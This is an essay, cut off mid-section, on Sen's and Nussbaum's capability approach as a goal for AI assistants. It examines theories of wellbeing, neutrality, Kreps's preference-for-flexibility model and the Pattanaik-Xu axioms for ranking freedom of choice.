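# The capability approach as a basis for AI systems that support human flourishing

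## What the capability approach says about how a life is going

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, read, move about, look after their children or take part in politics. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice around it. It is most familiar from work on poor countries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme uses it as a broader alternative to measures such as growth in national income per head. More recently, some designers and AI researchers have proposed it as a goal for the systems they build.

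An AI system built to help people needs some account, written or not, of what helping them means. Suppose an assistant advises a man who has just lost his job. Its makers could count it a success if he ends the month in better spirits, gets the job he asked for, ends up healthy and in good company, or has more good options than before, whichever he takes. He could get one of these results without the others. He might cheer up because he has stopped looking for work, or get the job he wanted and find that it ruins his health.

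The first three of those standards correspond to three theories of wellbeing. Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it, and a theory of wellbeing is an account of what that ultimately consists in. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns (2017) sets out the usual classification, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in pleasure over pain, so the best life for someone is the happiest one. According to desire theory, it consists in getting what one wants, though defenders usually count only informed desires, since people want some things that harm them. According to objective-list theory, certain goods, such as health and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Critics charge this last view with paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's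 choice for their own good.

The capability approach emphasizes the man's fourth possible benefit, having more good openings. Whether this makes the approach a fourth theory of wellbeing is disputed, but Sen came to it through an argument about equality.

### Sen's case against utility and resources

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should want people to have equally. He examined three answers. Two measure a person's position by utility, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires, and the third measures it by goods. He tested each principle mainly by applying it to a particular case and asking whether people could accept the result.

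A utilitarian wants total utility to be as large as possible, regardless of who enjoys it. Suppose she has a fixed sum of money to divide between two people. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other, whom Sen called a pleasure-wizard. Each extra unit of money a person receives adds less utility than the one before, so the total is greatest when one more unit would add the same amount of utility for either person.

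Sen gave no figures beyond the one-half, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, and utility rises with the square root of income. An equal split gives the pleasure-wizard a utility of about 7.1 and the disabled man about 3.5, for a total of 10.6. Giving the pleasure-wizard 80 units and the disabled man 20 raises the total to about 11.2, the highest possible, so the utilitarian must choose that split. The disabled man, who already got less utility from the same income, now has less income too, and his utility drops to about 2.2.

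Sen acknowledged that a disabled person may well get more out of an extra unit of money than other people do, in which case the same calculation favours the disabled person. His objection is that the utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee this.

One natural fix is to equalise utility itself, giving priority to whoever has the least. That rule helps the disabled man as long as he is unhappy. Sen then imagined that the man was as content as anybody else because he had a jolly disposition, low aspirations, or a faith that promised him a reward after death. The man still could not get about, but he had no shortfall in utility, so a rule based on utility alone gave no reason to help him.

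The third answer came from the political philosopher John Rawls, who measured advantage by "primary goods", things that any rational person would presumably want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Sen granted that this measure is attractive because nobody gets extra money for having expensive tastes. But it treats two people with the same income and the same rights as equally well off even if one of them cannot walk. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the disabled person is worse off in two ways. She can reach fewer places, and she must buy a wheelchair out of an income that the other person can spend entirely on other things.

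Rawls had defended leaving such cases aside because he thought hard cases distract moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs also vary with their health, climate, working conditions and body size. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) gave an example that does not involve disability. Of two poor men, one has more money and eats more food, but he is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. It would be perverse to say that he has the higher standard of living because he eats more.

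Sen reached his own proposal by elimination. The contented man who cannot walk has the same goods as other people and is just as happy, and helping him may be an expensive way to produce utility. If he still has a claim to help, it must rest on something other than goods or utility. Sen suggested the missing element is "a person being able to do certain basic things", such as moving about, getting enough to eat or taking part in the life of the community.

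Sen's argument assumes that a man who cannot move about still has a claim to help even if he is content. A hedonist can answer that a truly content man needs nothing, and that we want to help him because we suspect he isn't content. Sen had no proof against this. He relied on his audience finding it harder to believe than the claim that being able to move about matters in itself. Many people will agree with him, particularly where the contentment is an adaptive preference, meaning that the man has come to want less because his circumstances are poor. Sen also meant the argument to count against theories that combine utility and primary goods, since they would still overlook the claim of a contented man who has enough of both. He did not conclude that happiness is irrelevant, and he criticised Rawls for giving it no direct weight.

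In the 1985 lectures, Sen also criticized a third reading of utility, popular among economists, on which people's choices reveal what is good for them. He thought that this confuses choosing with benefiting. People choose some things for the sake of a great-aunt or the glory of a football team, and the choice alone does not show whose good they had in mind. An AI system that uses people's choices to learn what benefits them faces the same problem.

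### Functionings, capabilities and real freedom

In the literature that grew out of these lectures, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading or caring for a child. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if they choose to. Being ill and taking part in a criminal network are also functionings. Robeyns argues for keeping the definitions neutral in this way, so that deciding which functionings are worth having remains a separate step that somebody has to defend.

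Sen's best-known illustration of the difference compares two people who are going without food. One is very poor and has nothing to eat, and the other is fasting for religious reasons. They may be equally undernourished, in which case their functionings are alike in terms of nourishment, but the person who is fasting could eat tonight and the poor person could not. A delivery of food would help the poor person a great deal and change little for the person who is fasting.

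Sen drew a more debatable conclusion from cases like this. Suppose someone can live in any of four ways, A to D, and chooses A, and then B, C and D become unavailable. She goes on living exactly as she would have anyway, yet Sen thought it "not absurd" to say that her standard of living has fallen somewhat. He still gave special importance to the life a person actually leads. He also suggested that describing functionings more fully could account for the lost options while still considering only what a person actually achieves. Choosing A when B is available would then be a different functioning from doing A when there is no alternative, so fasting would be a different functioning from starving.

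An opportunity counts only if it is a real freedom, meaning that the person has the means and conditions needed to use it and not just a right on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would try to stop, but who has no transport and lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Another woman might live next door to the polling station and also lack the capability, because she would risk violence if she went in. A third woman who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

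Robeyns proposes describing capabilities as more or less robust, according to how likely a person would be to succeed if they tried. She finds the all-or-nothing view of opportunity that these examples suggest too crude. An equally talented man and woman, she observes, may both have the opportunity to succeed in a profession, while biases against women make his chances better than hers. It would be false to say that the woman lacks the capability, but saying only that both have it hides the difference in their chances.

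### From resources to sets of options

A conversion factor is a personal, social or environmental condition that affects how far someone can turn a resource into a functioning. The standard example is a bicycle, which people want mainly because it gets them to places faster than walking. The functioning here is mobility, and how much of it an owner gets from the bicycle depends on all three kinds of condition.

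- Personal factors belong to the rider. Someone who learned to cycle as a child gets a great deal out of a bicycle, and someone who never learned, or whose legs will not do the work, gets little or nothing.
- Social factors come from other people and their rules. In a place where custom forbids women to cycle, a healthy woman with a good bicycle may be no more mobile than before.
- Environmental factors lie in the natural and built surroundings, such as the state of the roads or the presence of a cycle path.

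The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example that combines Sen's objections to judging a life by resources and by pleasure. A person without legs owns a bicycle and finds it delightful. She still has no transport, and her delight is no evidence that she would not welcome some.

Conversion factors also interact, and policy can alter many of them. Robeyns describes a person who cannot walk, has no wheelchair, and lives where the roads are bad and the buses inaccessible. If everyone in this position had a wheelchair, the roads and buses were usable, and passers-by normally helped, the same impairment would have a very different effect on what the person could do. This is among the more practical parts of the approach for anyone trying to help, because it shows where an intervention could work. For example, a ramp might help this person more than another gift of money.

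Social conditions can block a capability or raise the income a person needs to have it. Sen liked to cite Adam Smith's remarks on what it takes to appear in public without shame. The clothes and shoes this requires vary with local custom and generally cost more in a richer society. So two people in different countries may need very different incomes to have the same capability, even if their bodies and tastes are identical.

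In practice, people need several opportunities at once. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings they could achieve together, from which they choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent with few skills, in a society with little public provision. She could take a job that would bring in enough to feed the family, but work and travel would take up most of her day. Or she could stay at home and give her children the care they need. She can do either, but her capability set doesn't include doing both. If we assessed each functioning separately, we would miss this, and she would appear to be as well off as a neighbour who could pay for childcare and so do both.

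Other people's choices can also remove combinations. Robeyns credits this point to the economist Kaushik Basu and illustrates it with a family that can afford to send only one child to university. Each child has the opportunity when considered alone, but the youngest really has it only if no older sibling has already taken it.

In his early papers, Sen used "capability" for the whole set of opportunities open to a person, so each person had exactly one. Most later writers use the word for a single opportunity and speak of a person's capabilities in the plural, which is now the standard usage outside formal economics.

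### Wellbeing and agency

People sometimes use their options to help other people or causes they care about, even when doing so makes them worse off. *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, treats wellbeing and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. An agent, in Sen's sense, is someone who acts and brings about change, and whose success can be judged by her own values and objectives. Those objectives may include other things besides her own wellbeing.

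Sen combined this distinction with the one between having an opportunity and using it, which gives four questions to ask about the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, working in some of the most dangerous places on earth without a steady income.

| | Freedom: what is open to her | Achievement: what comes of it |
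|---|---|---|
| **Wellbeing** | She could have a safe and comfortable life, since the career is hers to take | She lives with danger and money worries |
| **Agency** | She can devote herself to the cause she believes in | The cause advances, or it doesn't |

A person's capability set is ordinarily meant to represent their wellbeing freedom. She had a lot of this freedom and used it to choose a life that is worse for her. If the cause succeeds, her agency achievement will be high while her wellbeing achievement stays low.

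Only some acts of kindness belong in the bottom row. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person helps out of sympathy when someone else's misery distresses her too and relieving it leaves her better off on balance, so the act promotes her own wellbeing. Her act is a commitment if she decides to help even though helping will leave her worse off on balance.

The distinction affects how a friend or a piece of software would help the campaigner. A helper concerned with her wellbeing achievement will urge her to come home. One concerned with her wellbeing freedom may let her go but try to get her old employer to keep a place for her, and one concerned with her agency may book her flight. An appeal to freedom does not decide among them, because wellbeing freedom and agency freedom are both freedoms. The helper therefore has to make a value judgement even before weighing one functioning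 against another. Robeyns reports that capability theorists differ on how large a part agency should play, and holds only that they cannot ignore it without good reason.

### Nussbaum's project

Nussbaum shares Sen's focus on what people can do and be, but she uses it to build a minimal theory of justice, while Sen uses it to evaluate lives and social arrangements. Sen declines to fix a list of the capabilities that matter because he thinks the people concerned should settle that through public reasoning and democratic decision. Nussbaum argues from human dignity to ten central capabilities, which she would have every constitution guarantee to each citizen up to a threshold. She also distinguishes three kinds of capability. "Basic capabilities" are what people are born with, such as a newborn's potential for speech, and "internal capabilities" are the skills and powers that develop from them.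 A "combined capability" is an internal capability together with the outside conditions that allow a person to use it. A woman who is fit to walk but may not legally leave the house without a male relative has the internal capability but not the combined one. Most other writers use "capability" to mean combined capability.

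## Does aiming at options avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing?

The makers of an AI system will not settle which theory of wellbeing is true before they release it, and aiming at options seems to let them do without an answer. Suppose the assistant advising the man who lost his job finds him two more job openings and a training course he can afford. It seems to have helped him whichever theory is true. The argument runs as follows.

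1. Theories of wellbeing disagree about which lives go best.
2. Each theory can count more options as a good thing for a person to have.
3. A system that widens people's options does not have to judge between the theories.
4. So such a system commits itself to none of them.

The claim that more options can be good under all these theories of wellbeing, even though the theories disagree, depends on treating options as means to whatever each theory values. For a hedonist, an extra option is another possible source of pleasure. For a desire theorist, it is another thing the person may turn out to want, and for an objective-list theorist, it may be another chance at health or friendship. The economist Robert Sugden argues similarly that more opportunity is in everyone's interest because it lets people satisfy whatever preferences they have.

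The claim is too strong if it covers every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the choice between two equally effective and sustainable brands of washing liquid, which hardly improves a life on any theory. It also points out that being able to kill or to pollute is a capability, if the word is value-neutral. The makers would have to leave out trivial and harmful options, and how to select from the rest is a separate dispute. Even if they did that well, the conclusion would still be unclear, because a system could avoid committing to a theory in several ways.

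### Neutral in what respect?

Neutrality means not favouring one conception of the good life over others. A system is neutral in aim if its makers do not set out to promote any one conception. It is neutral in justification if their reasons for the design do not depend on any one conception being right, and neutral in effect if the design does not make some ways of living easier or more common than others.

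A policy can be neutral in its aim and justification and still favour some ways of life in its effects. Suppose a public library buys whatever books its readers request most. The librarians are not trying to promote any religion, and they can defend the policy to readers of every faith, but the largest local religion will still end up with the most shelves. An assistant that searches online vacancies would have a similar effect. It would find far more paid jobs than openings for a life of prayer or of caring for a parent, and some of its users would probably drift towards paid work as a result.

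We therefore can't expect changes in people's options to have neutral effects. Almost any such change will affect how some people live, and it will rarely help all ways of living equally.

Neutrality of aim is much easier to achieve, but it shows less, because a system can have it while its justification depends on a theory of wellbeing. The makers of an assistant might aim only at options because they are convinced that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants and that a long list of options is the best way to provide it. Their system would not push anyone towards a particular life, but their reason for building it that way would depend on desire theory, which a hedonist would have no cause to accept.

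So the argument is most interesting as a claim about justification. It would succeed if a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could each justify the same policy of widening options by their own theory.

### Kreps's preference for flexibility

Economists have a precise argument for valuing options under uncertainty, although they developed it for uncertainty about tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how a person ranks menus, which are sets of options she will later choose from. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it, and called this a preference for flexibility. He also allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone.

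Having more options can be valuable to someone who does not yet know what she will want. Suppose she is booking a restaurant for tomorrow and can choose one that serves only chicken, one that serves only fish, or one that serves both. She thinks she is equally likely to want chicken or fish. A meal is worth 10 to her if it is what she wants and 4 if it is not. Either single-dish restaurant is worth 7 on average, and the one that serves both is worth 10, because she can decide when she gets there. If she already knew she would want fish, the restaurant that serves both would be worth no more to her than the fish restaurant.

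The general formula is:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

A is the menu, and each s is a state the person might be in when she chooses, such as wanting fish. The probability of that state is p(s), and u(x, s) is how good option x would be for her in it. The formula multiplies the highest u(x, s) of any option x in A by p(s) for each state, and adds up the results.

Kreps showed that, when the number of options is finite, three conditions are enough for a person to rank menus as if she were using such a formula, meaning that some set of states and scores reproduces her ranking. She must rank all menus consistently, and she must have a preference for flexibility. Also, if adding certain options would not improve a menu, adding them to a longer version of that menu must not improve it either.

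Adding an option to A either raises each maximum or leaves it unchanged, so V cannot fall, whatever the probabilities. One might therefore replace states with theories of wellbeing. Then p(s) is the makers' confidence in theory s, and u(x, s) is how good option x is for the user if that theory is true. Makers who thought hedonism almost certainly true and makers who thought it almost certainly false would agree that the larger set of options is at least as good as the smaller one, which is the kind of agreement the neutrality argument needs.

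The problem with this substitution is that the diner will know by tomorrow evening whether she feels like fish, and will order accordingly, but she won't know whether hedonism is true. Taking the maximum for each state means assuming that she will pick whatever is best in that state. With theories in place of states, it means assuming that she will pick the most pleasant option if hedonism is true and the one she most wants if desire theory is true. Her choices might happen to fit the true theory, but she has no way to check, and the formula gives no reason to expect it.

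Even for ordinary tastes, a further condition is that a person's later choices match the ones she expected to make. Ahn and Sarver (2021) modelled both how a person ranks menus and how she later chooses from them. They worked out when she correctly anticipates her later choices and when she completely overlooks some of the states that arise. For example, someone might choose a hotel for its pool and tennis court, then find on arrival that she only wants to sleep.

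People sometimes prefer to have fewer options. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to cover this preference. A man who is giving up smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes, because he expects to smoke them if they are there.

### Television, a walk and a marathon

A small example with invented scores shows how much depends on the way a user chooses. An assistant suggests ways for her to spend her free evenings, and theories of wellbeing differ on how good each would be for her.

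| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A walk | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Marathon training | 2 | 9 | 8 |

At first the user can choose only television or the walk. The best available score is 6 under hedonism, for television, and 5 under each of the other two theories, for the walk. Then the assistant finds a running club with an open place on its marathon programme. The best score stays at 6 under hedonism and rises to 9 and 8 under the other two. If the user could be relied on to choose by the true theory, makers who held any of the three could therefore approve of the longer menu.

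Suppose instead that she does whatever she most wants to do. She used to take the walk, and now she trains for the marathon, because she has always wanted to run one and is willing to be cold and sore for months. Her score rises from 5 to 9 by desire theory and from 5 to 8 by the objective list, but falls from 5 to 2 by hedonism. If hedonism is true, the assistant has made her life worse by giving her another option, even though she can still have every pleasure she could have before.

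A hedonist could not defend the extra option as a gamble either. Television was already her most pleasant option, so adding the marathon could not increase her pleasure and would reduce it if she chose to run. If she chose her evenings by pleasure, she would have kept watching television, and the running club would have made no difference to her score on any theory.

To allow for this, we can replace the maximum in Kreps's formula with the score of the option the user picks. If c(A) is her choice from menu A, the expected value is W(A) = Σ p(s) × u(c(A), s), and W can fall when the menu gets longer. In the example, W starts at 5 because the walk scores 5 on every theory. If the makers give the three theories equal weight, W rises to about 6.3 when she chooses the marathon from the longer menu. But if they put more than about 54 per cent of their confidence in hedonism and split the rest evenly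 between the other two theories, the longer menu has the lower expected value. If the user always chose by the true theory, lengthening the menu would never lower the expected value, however the makers divided their confidence.

Defenders of the argument can reply that one evening proves little. Most people know more about their own pleasures than an assistant does, so over thousands of evenings longer menus may well raise people's scores by hedonism too. I find no fault in the logic of that reply, but

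 it replaces the neutrality argument with a prediction about how well people choose, which evidence could overturn. The neutrality argument was supposed to hold without any such prediction.

Another reply is that the user's own view of the good life should decide, because the life is hers. This policy is neutral between ways of living, since it would help one user relax in front of the television and another run a marathon, but that does not make it neutral between theories of wellbeing. A hedonist thinks that a person who prefers the marathon can be mistaken about what is good for her. If the system's makers believe that she is better off simply because she got what she preferred, they have adopted desire theory. If they believe that the decision is hers even when she ends up worse off, they are appealing to respect for her agency, and their case no longer depends on her wellbeing.

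How much confidence to place in each theory also matters when the assistant can't add every option. Suppose it has room for one more suggestion, either the running club or a comedy night that scores 10 by hedonism, 4 by desire theory and 2 by the objective list. Suppose too, generously, that the user will choose by whichever theory is true. The marathon raises the best available scores by 0, 4 and 3, and the comedy night raises them by 4, 0 and 0. If the theories have equal weight, the marathon is the better addition. If the makers put 60 per cent of their confidence in hedonism and 20 per cent in each of the others, the comedy night is better, by 2.4 points to 1.4.

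That sum also treats a point of pleasure as equal to a point of satisfied desire. Doubling every hedonist score would have the same effect on it as doubling the weight on hedonism. Kreps's formula has the same ambiguity, since a ranking of menus does not fix the probabilities. Dekel and colleagues obtained the uniqueness his model lacked by enriching the set of things people choose between, and Ahn and Sarver identified both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities by combining choices of menus with later choices from them. But these methods recover a person's expectations about her own tastes. They could not show how likely hedonism is to be true, so the makers would have to supply that weight themselves.

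The argument therefore supports neutrality of aim. It supports neutrality of justification only under the demanding conditions that users choose by the true theory and that adding one option does not mean leaving out another. Some defenders of the capability approach are content to give up neutrality in its usual form. Lowry argues in *Beyond Equality of What* that liberals cannot adequately answer Sen's criticism of Rawls within a conventionally neutral framework, and supports the capability approach partly because it makes room for public debate about wellbeing and the good life. Rawls's primary goods look neutral because they are useful for almost any plan of life. Examining what people can do with those goods, as Sen wanted, gives up some of that apparent neutrality because it requires asking which doings and beings are worth looking at.

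### A framework or a theory?

Perhaps the approach is only a way of organising information about people's lives, and designers can add whatever theory of wellbeing they like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers generally treat it as a flexible framework with many uses, not as a precise theory of wellbeing. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash calls it a "thin" framework that "thicker" theories can fill in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a capability theory of justice would have to add a metric, specifying which capabilities are valuable, and a rule for distributing them.

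Robeyns, who has worked out this reading in most detail, argues that capability theorists use several accounts of wellbeing, depending on their purpose. A teenager choosing between becoming a doctor and finding a job that leaves time for a family may ask what she really wants, and so use a desire theory in which the desires are for functionings. Researchers measuring poverty across a country will select things they have reason to believe are good for people, such as health, education and shelter, which is closer to an objective list. They could also defend this selection as a safe guess about what most people want.

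Nussbaum thinks all versions of the capability approach share a focus on choice and freedom, but Robeyns thinks a theory may concentrate on capabilities, functionings or a mixture. For example, a welfare state with generous benefits might fairly require people to learn the main local language if they can, rather than only offer them lessons. On her view, whether to concentrate on capabilities depends partly on whether one already endorses neutrality. If she is right, designers may aim at options because they already endorse neutrality, but they cannot then cite the approach as evidence that their system is neutral.

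The capability approach also probably doesn't have room for every theory of wellbeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all versions of the approach share a core commitment to conceiving of wellbeing in terms of capabilities and functionings. Hedonists reject this because they think only happiness ultimately counts, though they may agree that being healthy and having friends usually make people happy. Robeyns therefore finds it implausible to treat hedonism as a special case of the capability approach, on which many aspects of a life are valuable.

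John Stuart Mill's work makes it hard to draw a sharp line between the capability approach and utilitarianism. He was a utilitarian who held that happiness is what ultimately matters, yet Qizilbash (2006), in *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill*, finds a form of capability approach in his work. This is probably because Mill thought the capability to be happy was important and took happiness to consist partly in exercising higher faculties, not just in feeling content. A hedonist who cared only about how pleasant experiences feel would value using those faculties for the feelings it produced, and would have little reason to adopt the core of the capability approach.

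The philosopher L. W. Sumner makes a related objection to Sen. He argues that Sen's theory and Mill's can each be interpreted subjectively or objectively, and that they differ only slightly when interpreted the same way. Sen often writes of the lives that people "have reason to value". His view comes close to an informed desire theory if a person's own values supply the reasons, but it looks much more like an objective list if she can have reason to value something that she would not value even on reflection. Sumner adds that Sen and Mill had different purposes and so were not really rivals, which a defender of the framework reading could accept.

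It is harder to avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing when we compare people. *Two cheers for capabilities* (Arneson, 2012) examines what standard a broadly egalitarian theory of justice should use for such comparisons. If one person can do everything another can and more, we can say who has more options without a theory of wellbeing. Usually, though, each can do some things that the other can't, and then we need some view about which of those things matter more. Arneson is also among the critics who have accused Sen and Nussbaum of covertly relying on perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are objectively better and may be promoted for that reason.

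Olsaretti (2005), in *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*, also finds a substantive view of wellbeing in the approach, but she is sympathetic to it. She was answering the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that Sen either stretches the word "freedom" too far or has an implausibly "athletic" picture of wellbeing, in which people benefit by actively doing things. A baby benefits from being fed without exercising any freedom. Olsaretti proposed that wellbeing consists in valuable functionings that the person endorses, meaning that she has a positive attitude towards them. On this view, a marathon that someone trains for and hates does not contribute to her wellbeing, even if running is good for people in general, and neither does an evening spent wholeheartedly on something worthless.

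Freedom then matters because of its connection with endorsement. Olsaretti argues that people are more likely to endorse what they do if they chose it freely, and that they can choose more freely if they are also able to go without it. This is a reason to offer a person exercise classes and leave her free to skip them. The connection is empirical, and Olsaretti discusses the objection that people may well endorse some things they are forced to do, such as being well nourished. Her proposal explains well why options matter for wellbeing, but it relies on a particular theory of wellbeing to do so. A hedonist would count an enjoyable evening whether or not it was worthwhile, and an objective-list theorist may count good health even in a person who doesn't care about it.

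Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, reject the search for a capability theory in Sen's work. They argue that the standard interpretation has him replace utility with capability but still judge a society by measuring how each individual is doing. In their view, capability is a heuristic in his idea of justice. It helps people think about justice, but is not what a just society should distribute.

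The framework reading seems the most accurate description of a varied literature, but it is less useful to somebody who has to build a system. A thin framework can avoid committing to a theory of wellbeing because it does not yet recommend anything. A working assistant has to suggest the running club or the comedy night, and by then its makers will have settled what the framework left open, intentionally or not.

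### Options as a matter of respect

Another reason to care about people's options is respect for them as agents, who are entitled to act on their own aims. This reason does not depend on whether options make their lives go better. Someone can believe that the user who takes up marathon training is making herself worse off, and still think that she should decide what to do with her evening and that an assistant should not hide the running club from her.

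Respect avoids the difficulty with Kreps's formula, since it does not require her to choose by the true theory. It also suits an institution better than a person thinking about her own life. Robeyns observes that philosophers usually ask what makes a life go well for the person living it, while governments must also ask what they may properly aim at. Respect for autonomy may rule out an outcome as a policy goal even if that outcome would be good for people. The same could be true of a company whose assistant advises millions of strangers. Its staff could have firm opinions about wellbeing and still think it wrong to steer users by them.

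Respect for people's choices is a moral commitment, though, and people can reject it. A utilitarian who is also a hedonist will ask why anyone should respect a choice that makes the chooser miserable and benefits nobody else. So the makers of a system that relies on respect avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing by taking a position on how much a person's authority over her own life counts when it conflicts with her good. They will need to apply that position whenever a user wants something likely to harm her.

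Sugden argues that society, or a theorist, could use Sen's capability approach to judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly, and he cites Nussbaum's work as evidence. In *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash replies that this criticism succeeds against a narrow reading of the approach, which Sen himself faults for leaving too little room for liberty, but has less force against a broad one. He also defends Nussbaum. In his view, she follows Mill in leaving people free to act on any desires they have as long as they do not harm others.

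Respecting people and widening their options can also lead to different designs. Respect most clearly forbids interference, such as hiding an option from a user or deceiving her about it. We need a further argument, perhaps about a duty to help or about what the user has asked for, to show that an assistant should also find her new options. Users sometimes want fewer options. Suppose a user who is trying to stop gambling asks her assistant to block betting sites for a year and to ignore any later request to unblock them. A system that maximised her options would refuse, while one that respected her agency would have good reason to agree. It would then have to decide what to do if she changed her mind before the year ended.

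## Measuring how much freedom a set of options gives

A system told to widen people's options must be able to tell when one set of options offers more freedom than another. This is easy only when one set contains everything in the other. But the assistant advising the man who lost his job may have to choose between looking for two jobs near his home and looking for three in another city. Much of the economics literature on such comparisons responds to a theorem that makes them look very simple.

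### Three axioms that lead to counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for ranking menus. Here A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ∼ B means that they offer the same.

- **Indifference between single-option menus:** {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. All menus with one option offer the same freedom.
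- **Strict monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Having a second option is always better, as far as freedom goes, than having only one.
- **Independence:** if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Suppose also that there are finitely many options and that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Then the only ranking that satisfies the axioms is the one in which A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B.

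An example with job offers shows why. Indifference between single-option menus gives {baker} ∼ {nurse}, and adding "driver" to both gives {baker, driver} ∼ {nurse, driver} by independence. Similarly, {driver} ∼ {clerk}, and adding "nurse" to both gives {nurse, driver} ∼ {nurse, clerk}. So {baker, driver} ∼ {nurse, clerk}, although the two menus have no job in common. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

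Larger menus then offer more freedom than smaller ones. Strict monotonicity gives {baker, driver} ≻ {baker}, and by independence this still holds when we add the same jobs to both menus. So removing an option from a menu always reduces freedom. If we remove one job from a menu of three, the remaining menu offers the same freedom as every other menu of two.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and later writers have mostly tried to identify which axiom is at fault. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) does this by weakening the axioms. If adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only rankings that satisfy the axioms are counting and a trivial ranking in which all menus are equal. If independence also applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the axioms permit rules that count options up to some limit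 and ignore any beyond it. An assistant using such a rule might treat each job offer up to the fifth as a gain in freedom, but not the sixth. All these rules still depend only on the number of options, so Foster concluded that indifference between single-option menus is the key axiom. Some machine learning researchers use a measure related to counting, which gives in bits a person's power over what happens next.

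### Awful options, washing powder and a red car

People usually defend the axiom of indifference between single-option menus by saying that a person with one option has no choice to make, whatever the option is. But combined with the independence axiom, it also implies that three options a person finds awful offer as much freedom as three she finds excellent. Sen thought this absurd. On his view, freedom includes the opportunity to achieve things one has reason to value, and a menu of awful options gives little of that. Foster thinks the indifference axiom makes sense if we know nothing about the options except that they differ, but is hard to defend once we know what the person prefers.

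In *Freedom Counts* (2023), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to make comparisons of this kind. Participants read about two men who needed the same low-risk operation and whose insurance plans covered different hospitals. Each hospital had one rating for its staff, excluding doctors, and one for comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

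In one pair, each man could use only one hospital. One man's hospital scored 80 per cent on both ratings, and the other's scored 60 per cent. Fifty-five per cent of participants said the men had the same freedom, as the axiom requires, and 42 per cent said the man with the better hospital had more. Participants agreed far more about which plan they preferred, with 87 per cent choosing the one with the better hospital.

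Strict monotonicity is hard to defend for trivial options, such as a second brand of washing powder that cleans no better than the first, an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The three axioms together also rule out saying that the second brand adds only a little freedom, because they imply that someone who can study medicine and choose between two washing powders has as much freedom as someone who can study medicine, law or engineering. We can't simply exclude washing powder from the options that matter, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the choice would become relevant if one brand turned out to affect people's health.

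The survey also included a harder case, in which the added option was bad. When a plan covering two good hospitals gained a third that scored 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort, 55 per cent of participants said the plan now gave more freedom. Thirty per cent saw no difference, and 15 per cent thought the shorter list gave more.

The standard objection to independence is that it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one traveller can only go by blue car, another can only go by train, and the two have equal freedom. If both can now also use a red car, the train traveller gains a new way of travelling, while the other gains only a choice of car colour. Independence implies that they still have equal freedom. The example also counts against Foster's weaker version of the axiom, which he regarded as uncontroversial, because the example only involves adding the same option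 to both sets.

Similarity mattered less to the survey's participants than this example suggests. When a plan with two nearly identical hospitals added a third much like them, 73 per cent said the plan gave more freedom, compared with 75 per cent when the new hospital had clearly different strengths. This is a weaker test than two cars that differ only in their paint, though, because two hospitals with similar ratings are still different places.

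### Using preferences to weigh options

One response to Sen's objection is to rank menus by how good their best option is for the person choosing. Three excellent options then rank above three awful ones, and a second washing powder adds nothing. But any other option the person would not choose also adds nothing. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this rule, she has as much freedom when engineering is the only career open to her as when she can choose from a wide range that includes it.

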